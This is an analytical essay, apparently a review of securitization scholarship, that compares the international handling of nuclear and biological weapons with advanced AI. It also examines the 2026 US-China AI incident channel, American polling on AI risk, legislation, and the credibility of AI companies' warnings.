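The ten issues provide fewer than ten independent tests, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The number of successes also depends on how a scholar divides the subject. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find no successful macrosecuritization of nuclear weapons, while Sears's narrower categories produce two. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would have added limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which he considers an excellent example of great powers cooperating.

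Sears studied three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. The AI case is the least conclusive because he defended his dissertation a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few heads of government had thought much about the danger. The lack of a consensus then may only mean that it was too early for one to have formed.

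### The bomb

Some scientists saw the danger of an arms race before the atomic bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the weapon. The two leaders decided to keep the project secret and ordered inquiries into Bohr's activities.

After Hiroshima, the view that humanity's survival was at stake gained official support. In March 1946 a committee advising the US State Department proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and the most dangerous nuclear plants, so that no country could lawfully run them alone. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June and added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted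 every country to ban and destroy the weapons first. Either order would have required one side to trust the other in the meantime. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, and by the end of the year the talks were deadlocked.

Sears's variables fit this history well. The wartime alliance was breaking up while one member had a monopoly on the bomb, and leaders on both sides distrusted each other. But this does not show that the national framing caused the failure. Within weeks of Hiroshima, and ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb. If he would have done so whatever the Americans said, the rivalry produced both the framing and the failure, and better arguments about humanity would have changed little.

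Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer a different explanation. A warning that humanity might end implies that humanity's time is finite, but sovereign states operate as though they will go on indefinitely, so taking the warning seriously would mean changing the system of states itself. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find that policymakers in both the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992 tended to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity could live with forever. If this explanation is right, the end of a rivalry would not be enough to make states act.

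In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) points to *ontological security*, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, to explain why nuclear powers don't disarm. A country that thinks of itself as a nuclear power would lose part of its identity if it gave up its warheads. Lewis-Jones proposes starting with repairing relations between the great powers and moving towards "common security", in which states seek safety together with their adversaries.

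### Why the bomb stayed

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears to ask how states adopted nuclear weapons, which could destroy them, and why they still have them. It gives more weight to early disagreement about the danger. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the threat, states had organized their defences around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

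The article also examines who bears the risk. Many people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer but risks far greater destruction if it fails. If it has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year, a president who serves for eight years faces a risk of about 4 per cent, but the risk over two centuries is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.995^200). People alive now receive most of the benefit and pass most of the expected harm to other countries and later generations, so each generation can find the gamble reasonable until deterrence fails.

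Few voters seem to make this calculation deliberately. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war could well kill them, yet most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. They seem to see it as a problem for the distant future that they can do nothing about. Politicians who hold office for only a few years have little reason to think differently.

National rivalry is only part of this explanation. A government that cared equally about everyone alive, including foreigners, could still pass the risk to their descendants. Replacing the nation with humanity as the referent object would help only if humanity included people not yet born.

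### From the bomb to superintelligence

In 2024, Futerman used Sears's findings to argue that declaring a race for national survival helps to start one. Once officials believe their state must build superintelligence first, they will hurry even if no rival is close. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead.

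The same belief makes a pause look like surrender, a joint project with China look like handing over a weapon, and even modest safety rules look like a distraction from winning. If security agencies then take control, outside scientists lose influence, as those who wanted international control of atomic energy did in the 1940s. Futerman thinks AI experts should therefore be careful how they describe the danger, since experts helped shape how governments understood nuclear winter and the ozone hole.

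He also argues that if advanced AI is as expensive as Aschenbrenner expects, governments might never pay for it unless somebody convinces them that the nation's survival depends on it. Without that belief, a pause would only mean declining to spend a vast sum on something dangerous. This argument is weaker now, because private investors have paid for enormous data centres without any Manhattan Project, and the companies have commercial reasons to race whatever governments think is at stake.

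Talk of national survival can still lead to looser rules for those companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned about "hostile foreign adversaries" weaponizing AI. The same year, Amazon told the US government that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security. A company with a commercial interest was advising officials on how to protect the nation, which is how Sears expects domestic groups to influence policy.

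Futerman went too far when he wrote that if national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is dangerous by definition. A reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition, and Futerman conceded that he had worded the claim poorly. He replied that the definition of failure already includes an inadequate response, so the point to dispute is whether a national framing causes that failure. He added that the definition is slippery, because states might deal with a danger effectively even if an appeal to humanity had failed.

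That reply avoids circularity only if a scholar can tell which account prevailed without looking at the outcome. If the only evidence that leaders thought in national terms is that they built weapons, it can't show that national thinking leads to weapons. Cabinet minutes and private letters from before the decision would be better evidence. The comparison also has to account for what states would give up by showing restraint. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but no country had a substitute for the atomic bomb. In some of Sears's successes, states may have had little to lose by agreeing.

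### When a national fear protects everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that national rivalry can prevent states from protecting humanity, but argue that national measures sometimes help them do so. Following Buzan and Wæver, they say that national securitizations have a *positive linkage* with a larger one when states share a definition of the threat, and a *negative linkage* when states regard one another as the threat.

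Suppose a government fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. It could require domestic developers to limit what their models can do in biology and suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. It would be acting for its own citizens, but preventing an epidemic at home would also protect people in the countries it could have spread to. Other governments share the motive, because each wants to keep its monopoly on force and would lose it to small groups with such weapons or to AI that nobody could control.

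A measure can help everyone even when its purpose is hostile. Washington might make AI companies guard their model weights so that China cannot copy them, and the same protections would keep the weights from criminals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think national action is a practical first step towards international agreement, because mobilizing one state is easier than beginning with many. States could then negotiate about the parts of the danger they cannot handle alone.

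They acknowledge that national securitization can also make things worse by encouraging states to militarize AI, take less care and perhaps attack a rival's data centres. They conclude that the result depends less on whom a government says it is protecting than on how it describes the threat and what it does about it. This improves on a simple opposition between nation and humanity. An American official who wants to protect the United States has a reason to talk to Beijing if the feared threat is escaped AI agents, but a reason to keep test results secret if it is Chinese supremacy.

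But most governments have both fears, and one measure can have both kinds of effect. Secrecy that keeps a model from Chinese spies also prevents Chinese scientists from checking whether it is safe, which worsens the security dilemma. Positive linkage is therefore most reliable for measures that reduce a shared danger without hiding anything or giving one side an advantage, such as screening DNA orders.

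### Who can claim the biological weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Sears counts it as a case in which great powers agreed about a threat to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite it as an example of positive linkage, saying that states first dismantled their programmes for national security reasons and only later moved to negotiate the treaty.

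The United States gave up its biological weapons before countries agreed on a treaty banning them, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say, but after Britain had proposed one. Britain, which had already abandoned its own offensive programme, proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 and presented a draft in July 1969. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons that November and endorsed the aims of the British draft in the same statement. The Soviet Union had wanted a single ban on chemical and biological weapons, but accepted a separate treaty in 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972.

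Nixon's reasons also fit both accounts. His advisers considered biological weapons unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer states would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. These reasons concerned the national interest, but Nixon also warned of global epidemics and said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction".

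Belfield asks whether the convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated. After signing, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest ever. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run it, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had ended their own. The convention provided no inspectors who could have reassured them, and negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001.

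The American decision to give up biological weapons is good evidence that defending the nation can also help defend humanity. The United States acted largely out of self-interest, and other countries had one fewer arsenal to fear. But it was able to give up these weapons because it had nuclear weapons and expected little from biological ones. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons but chose to keep their biological weapons, so national self-interest does not reliably lead to restraint.

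The Soviet programme also weakens the case for relying on a consensus that humanity is in danger. The great powers publicly agreed on the danger, yet one of them secretly made it worse. Sears's case study covers the years of negotiation and ends in 1972, before the worst of the cheating. Counting the convention as a failure would make the role of rivalry look larger, but it would also leave one fewer success to compare with the failures.

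### How far the comparison carries to AI

AI resembles each of these weapons in different ways.

| | Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Biological weapons, 1969 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | Governments | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| What stopping would cost | A decisive weapon | Little, for a state with nuclear weapons | Profits, useful research and perhaps military power |
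| Evidence of the danger | Two destroyed cities | Known diseases and weapons tests | Incidents without mass deaths, and forecasts |
| Danger to its owner | Accidents and retaliation | An epidemic that spreads back | Loss of control |

The advantage a country could gain from AI looks more like that of nuclear weapons than that of biological weapons. Civilian benefits make restraint even harder, because a country that stopped developing AI would also give up medicines and income. Hatz describes models of a technology race that combine the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of competition for a patent. Barnhart's work on the Space Race, which Hatz also reviews, adds prestige as a motive. A government might therefore keep racing even after it stopped fearing an attack.

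AI's danger to the country that builds it favours cooperation. An atomic bomb normally destroys its target, but AI that escaped control could harm the country that built it before any other. Even a selfish government would then have a reason for restraint, if it believed the warning. By 1946 governments had already seen what an atomic bomb could do. They have to rely more on forecasts for AI, so the early disagreement described in the 2026 article could last longer.

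AI may not become a permanent danger as nuclear weapons did. Nuclear war is what Bostrom calls a *state risk*, which lasts as long as the weapons exist. People often treat superintelligence as a *transition risk*, which would end once someone had built it safely. But alignment might need constant repair, as computer security does, and each generation would then inherit some of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar temptation among companies today, comparing them to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings more money, but the top one kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

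### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, providing an early test of these arguments. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides were discussing uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect national interests to overlap on dangers of this kind.

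The two governments issued almost identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. In both, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", to meet again in or by November, and to create the incident channel. The White House text calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, while the Chinese text calls it AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing's foreign ministry "attaches importance" to the American position and says it respects the American wording, but does not adopt it.

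Neither of these passages mentions human survival. Around the summit, China stressed human control of advanced systems. Trump opposed new restrictions that could slow American development, though he said the authorities could intervene if necessary. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he did not want to share the American lead with China. The United States thus agreed to discuss a common danger while still wanting to protect its lead over China.

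Bessent described both aims on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the US-China dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November.

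Many practical details were still undefined on the eve of that summit. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

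The two governments will find it hard to agree on a threshold if they have different ideas of what AI endangers. Guo and Zhang describe a "holistic state logic" in China, under which officials treat threats as challenges to social stability and national development. Beijing might want an alert when a foreign model spreads political rumours, but Washington might regard those rumours as protected speech. They would more easily agree on an alert for an escaped agent that damages a power grid.

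A government that alerts its rival to a failure would also reveal something about what its models can do and where its defences are weak. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. If officials believe they are in a race for national survival, they have a reason to delay an alert or leave out the details that would make it useful. National framing could therefore crowd out a shared interest even when both governments have formally accepted that interest.

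The September agreement supports the claim that rivals can cooperate on a danger they both fear, but it requires very little of either. Neither government promised to slow development, share a model or admit inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A prompt, detailed warning about an American or Chinese model would be better evidence of cooperation than the announcement, because the government sending it would have to reveal a weakness. A joint decision to stop a training run that both considered dangerous would be stronger evidence still, because each would give up progress it thinks it needs against the other.

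## Who makes the emergency claim, and who accepts it

A head of government would have to believe a warning about a dangerous training run before agreeing with a rival to stop it. The government would then have to defend the decision at home to voters, legislators and the companies doing the training, any of whom could resist it. These audiences have responded very differently to the claim that AI threatens survival.

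People can believe that AI is dangerous without ranking it among their country's most pressing problems, and even those who rank it there may not accept exceptional measures. Most Americans accepted both the danger and the response after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but opinion on AI is nowhere near that point. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46 per cent of Americans named terrorism as their top concern the month after the attacks, and that 92 per cent supported the invasion of Afghanistan.

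### How dangerous the public thinks AI is

In October 2026, pollsters for ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked Americans how much risk they saw of various harms from the growth of AI. The table shows the percentage who answered "high risk", as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Possible harm | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
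|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73 | over 50 | over 50 | over 50 |
| Loss of many jobs | 65 | over 50 | over 50 | over 50 |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62 | 68 | 63 | 55 |
| More economic inequality | 54 | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| Human extinction | 33 | 40 | 34 | 24 |

Majorities in both parties accept that AI endangers computer systems and jobs, while only a third of adults see a high risk to humanity. These harms differ in how likely they are as well as in who would suffer them, so the gap doesn't prove that people care more about workers than about humanity. AI agents had already broken into a real company that summer, whereas human extinction has no precedent.

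The share who fear extinction also depends on the wording. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent called extinction likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). When YouGov asked 20,810 adults in 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. But people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. YouGov had also just asked them about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development, which may have made them more worried. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether fear of extinction has grown since 2023.

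Many Americans think the danger is greater for society than for themselves. In the October poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a broader question in February and March and found that 41 per cent of employed people were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

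American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Thinks China Can Beat US in the AI Race* (2025) cites a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which trust in AI was 87 per cent in China and 32 per cent in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. Anyone who wants humanity to act together would have to persuade both publics.

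### How high the public ranks it

In Jain's survey, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25 per cent thought human extinction from AI likely but left AI off that list. About 2 per cent of all voters must therefore have thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen among everyone else. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to make little difference to how people rank it. Some may feel that nothing can be done, as many people do about nuclear war, and others may have answered "likely" without much thought.

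That survey predates the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, but household costs still ranked well ahead of AI in later polls. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half of 5,062 adults surveyed between 28 September and 4 October were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, while 73 per cent were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods and 74 per cent about the price of petrol and energy.

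AI ranks even lower when people have to name issues themselves. *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a guide to the American midterm elections in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, reports that Pew asked voters, without offering a list, what they most wanted candidates to talk about. The economy came first with 29 per cent and ethics in government second with 9 per cent, so AI cannot have scored above 9 per cent. But the same article says that AI regulation was among the main influences on votes in a September Emerson poll, along with the war in Iran, jobs and tariffs. Voters may call AI important when a pollster mentions it but rarely raise it unprompted.

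Chapman University first included questions about AI in its annual survey of American fears in April 2026. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 51.9 per cent of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics. This was the third most common fear, after corrupt officials and a new world war. The fear that AI would harm the economy came seventh, at 49.7 per cent. Both fears ranked high, but people can be very afraid of many things at once, and a government has to choose which to deal with first.

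### Support for slowing or stopping AI

Most Americans want tighter control of AI. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China.

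In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,330 citizens, 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found in October that nearly seven in ten of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, including 61 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to do more rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. Regulation is part of ordinary politics, so these answers don't show that people would accept exceptional measures.

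Questions about pace come closer. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 per cent wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23 per cent preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proved safe. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and both surveys worded their questions so that the alternative meant accepting mistakes or unproven safety, which few people will endorse.

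CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September 2026, in which most wanted AI development slowed but very few wanted it stopped completely. This is compatible with the support for a pause in the other poll, because a pause would end once AI was safe. But the two polls suggest that support shrinks as the measure becomes more drastic.

Support might also shrink if other countries did not slow down. Most people in the CBS poll thought the United States had to outpace China. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, and they split 51 to 49. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. Asking people whether they would accept a halt even if Chinese laboratories kept working would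 be a stricter test of consent.

Opposition to new data centres seems better evidence, because blocking them would mean giving up investment and construction jobs. About two-thirds of Americans opposed building more in the October poll by ABC News and its partners, as did 61 per cent of the Georgia voters. But the Georgians who objected mainly mentioned the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity use. They could support the moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed without believing AI threatens anyone's survival.

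### Fear and remedies

Someone who wants the public to accept stronger measures might try to frighten people. *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies* (McGillen, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, used four experiments to study when this works. McGillen measured what he calls *securitization attitudes*, meaning how much of a security threat people perceive after a securitizing move and how far they support a security response. He also tracked how people's fear changed over time and compared messages offering an effective remedy with those offering a weaker one.

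Moves that aroused fear and then reduced it were the most effective. People reacted more defensively when a message frightened them and did too little to calm them afterwards. This defensiveness contributed to lower threat perception and less support for action. McGillen measured it partly by whether people disparaged the message or suspected the speaker of manipulation.

He also expected "existential fear", his term for the fear of death, to affect securitization attitudes, but it did not. This result has little bearing on warnings of extinction, because worrying about one's own death is different from worrying that humanity will end.

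The thesis predates the public alarm about AI, so applying its main finding to AI is partly a guess. If it applies, a speaker who says AI will kill everyone needs a remedy that listeners believe in. Mandatory safety tests are easier to imagine working than a worldwide treaty that the United States and China would both have to obey. This could help explain why human extinction was the least effective campaign theme in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, though people may find losing a job more plausible than extinction.

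The choice of frame may also matter less than campaigners hope. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction shifted opinions only slightly.

### Bills and votes in Congress

Members of both parties in Congress want closer supervision of advanced AI. According to *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan announced plans in July 2026 for the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate the deployment of advanced models. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would suspend the development of very advanced AI until the federal government sets safety standards.

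The FRONTIER Act would be ordinary regulation. The Sanders and Casar bill proposes an exceptional measure, but the measure would still go through the usual debate and votes. Neither bill shows that Congress as a whole has accepted the emergency claim, because legislators can propose a bill without majority support.

A vote to impose real costs on companies is better evidence that lawmakers accept the claim. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 despite opposition from much of the industry. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but the next year he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislators had accepted the danger as a reason to regulate the companies, but neither bill would have ordered all of them to stop developing AI.

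Voters give members of Congress little reason to go further. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trust the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trust neither. A party could try to win over the 39 per cent, but it loses little by waiting while so few people base their vote on AI.

### Refusal in Washington, agreement in Brussels

President Trump rejects the claim that AI endangers humanity but warns of a danger to his own country. In November 2025 he said China could "easily catch" the United States if each state kept its own AI rules. When a reporter asked him on 10 September 2026 whether he was worried that AI could wipe out humanity, he said no. Știrile ProTV reports that he was worried about losing the AI race, which he said would leave the United States in a very bad position. He put the American lead over China at about a year.

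Trump's language became harsher after Amodei published his call for slower development on 12 September. Two days later, Trump wrote that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and likened it to warnings about climate change. dpa-AFX's *Trump Dismisses AI Safety Fears As 'hoax'* quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that the robots would not take over.

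At the end of September, Donald Trump welcomed a voluntary accord in which leading AI companies promised to police themselves. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. Mediafax's *Donald Trump, delir pe tema inteligenței artificiale* also reports him saying that whoever wins the AI race wins everything. On 6 November, while urging states to welcome the technology, he said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

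Trump's remarks about China have much of the form of a securitizing move, with a named rival and a race that one side wins outright. But he mostly wants fewer restrictions on AI companies, including one federal standard in place of fifty sets of state rules. He uses the national danger to argue that the government should leave AI alone, whereas Aschenbrenner used it to argue for a government takeover of the laboratories.

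Trump's government has done more to restrain AI than his words suggest. Mediafax's *Trump declară război alarmismului legat de AI* reports that it temporarily restricted one of Anthropic's most advanced models, and that Trump claimed his administration had stopped the company from doing bad or potentially bad things. Washington has also agreed to the incident channel with Beijing. Officials can evidently accept limits on a particular model or prepare for accidents while their president calls the warning that AI threatens humanity a hoax.

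The Los Angeles Times reports that 67 per cent of respondents in the AP-NORC survey disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But in Balzacq's terms, Trump is a more important enabling audience than the voters, because federal agencies answer to him and he can veto bills Congress passes.

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament, according to Bareis and colleagues. In October 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the working groups on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

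The EU has also accepted measures that place real burdens on developers. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks and report serious incidents, or face fines. These duties are still ordinary regulation and do not stop anyone from building a more capable model. It is hard to know how much the extinction warning contributed, because work on the act began well before ChatGPT. In late 2023, two months after von der Leyen's speech, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most capable models, partly to protect European developers.

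### Companies that warn about their own products

AI companies make the emergency claim, and they would bear much of the burden if governments acted on it. Their critics say the claim is good for business. Gebru and Bender think it makes the companies' engineers look indispensable. Bareis and colleagues describe "strategic opportunism" among famous Silicon Valley figures, whose alarming claims about AI bring them attention, political power and venture capital.

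AI companies can benefit commercially from warning that their products are dangerous. A product that might overpower humanity must be very capable, which appeals to investors. Regulation can also help large companies, since a company with billions in revenue can afford lawyers and safety tests that would put a small competitor out of business. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because of possible misuse. Critics called this a publicity stunt, and the model was weak by later standards.

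Much of the public is suspicious too. In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 American adults, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were encouraging the use of AI for. Seventy-eight per cent said to give themselves more power, and the same share said to replace human workers. But 71 per cent also said to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49 per cent must have believed that the companies wanted both power and scientific progress (78 + 71 − 100). Two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI.

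Trump has asked why the leaders of an industry would request rules that could hurt their own businesses. They might expect the rules to hurt their rivals more, or they might believe their own warnings. Their willingness to lose money helps to distinguish these explanations. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until the following March, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between and took the lead. A company that delays alone risks losing ground to its rivals, so its delay is better evidence of sincerity than a proposal that everyone slow down together, which would also preserve the leaders' position.

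Some employees have made sacrifices of their own. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he accused both it and OpenAI of playing with people's lives. According to dpa-AFX, he said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". This accusation does little to help either company's reputation, so it is hard to explain as marketing.

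Prominent scientists outside the companies give similar warnings. Bengio has spent his career mainly in universities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was writing about the loss of control long before ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. These scientists may gain fame or research money from their warnings, but they don't depend on selling AI models. Their warnings are strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell products, though they can't show what any particular executive believes, and a company can still profit from a sincere warning.

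Executives have also been more willing to warn of the danger in general than to accept particular laws. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, and he signed the statement on extinction the same month. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

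In September 2026, according to Mediafax, Altman said that a more cautious pace would be worth the drawbacks and that competition with China could not justify excessive risks. The companies' voluntary accord with Trump is a weak test of that commitment, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise once it becomes expensive. Amodei has gone further by asking for laws that would limit the pace of his own company's work. The test for both men will be whether they still support such a law when it sets a specific limit that their next model would exceed.

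## What each framing has been used to justify

Even when an AI company asks for a law limiting its own models, someone must decide who enforces the limit and against whom. That decision depends partly on what people want the law to protect. The table shows which responses are easiest to defend once an audience agrees that a particular referent object is in danger. It lists citizens' rights and public order separately because governments that protect one often restrict the other.

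| Referent object | Who acts | What they restrict | What they keep secret | Whom they ask to cooperate | What would end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Great powers or an international body | Training of the most capable models | Model weights and dangerous methods, but not test results | Every country that could build such models, including rivals | Broad agreement that the models are safe |
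| The state and its allies | Presidents, defence and intelligence agencies | Rivals' access to chips and models | Weights, test results, weaknesses in defences | Domestic companies and allies | A secure lead, or a deal with the rival |
| Workers | Legislatures and unions | Replacing or dismissing people by machine | Very little | Employers | New jobs or secure incomes |
| Citizens' rights | Legislatures, courts, regulators | Harmful uses, such as biased scoring | Personal data | Companies and public agencies | Nothing, since the rules are permanent |
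| Public order | Governments and censors | What models may say | Lists of forbidden content | Companies that offer chatbots | Officials' judgment that order is safe |

Framing AI as a threat to humanity justifies very different uses of secrecy than framing it as a threat to the state, especially over whether foreign scientists may check a dangerous model. Threats to workers and citizens' rights are hard to frame as an emergency, because emergency measures are meant to be temporary and people expect protection from unfair dismissal or biased software to last. Most measures meant to protect these groups, such as California's limits on automated dismissal, are ordinary laws.

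### A test for extraordinary measures

It is hard to say which measures are extraordinary when a technology is new, because people disagree about what the usual rules allow. Four questions make the test more definite:

1. Did the government use powers that depend on a declared emergency?
2. Did it bypass the legislature, or skip steps that the legislature requires?
3. Did it keep the measure or its reasons secret from the people affected?
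4. Did it override people's rights or contracts?

Governments do some of these things every day, as when tax inspectors read private accounts or defence ministries classify documents. A single "yes" therefore proves little, but a measure that earns several, without prior approval from a court or legislature, is well outside ordinary politics. It may still be wise, and Floyd's conditions for a justified emergency address that question. The four questions also don't cover whether anybody claimed that survival was at stake, so a measure can count as extraordinary even if no securitizing move preceded it.

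### Reporting duties and chip controls

President Biden's October 2023 order required companies to report training and test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence and collect information from it. The Act does not require a declared emergency. Biden used it only to collect information, not to make anyone build, stop or hand over a model. Republican critics objected that Congress had not meant the Act for regulating software. That is a reasonable complaint about bypassing the legislature, though the burden on companies was light.

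Another part of the order did use an emergency power. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The legal basis was a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Yet the order's official text, published by GovInfo, also directs agencies to consider the views of companies, unions, academics and civil society, as they would in ordinary policymaking.

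Trump revoked the reporting duty on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Congress had never voted on the duty, so he could end it without a vote.

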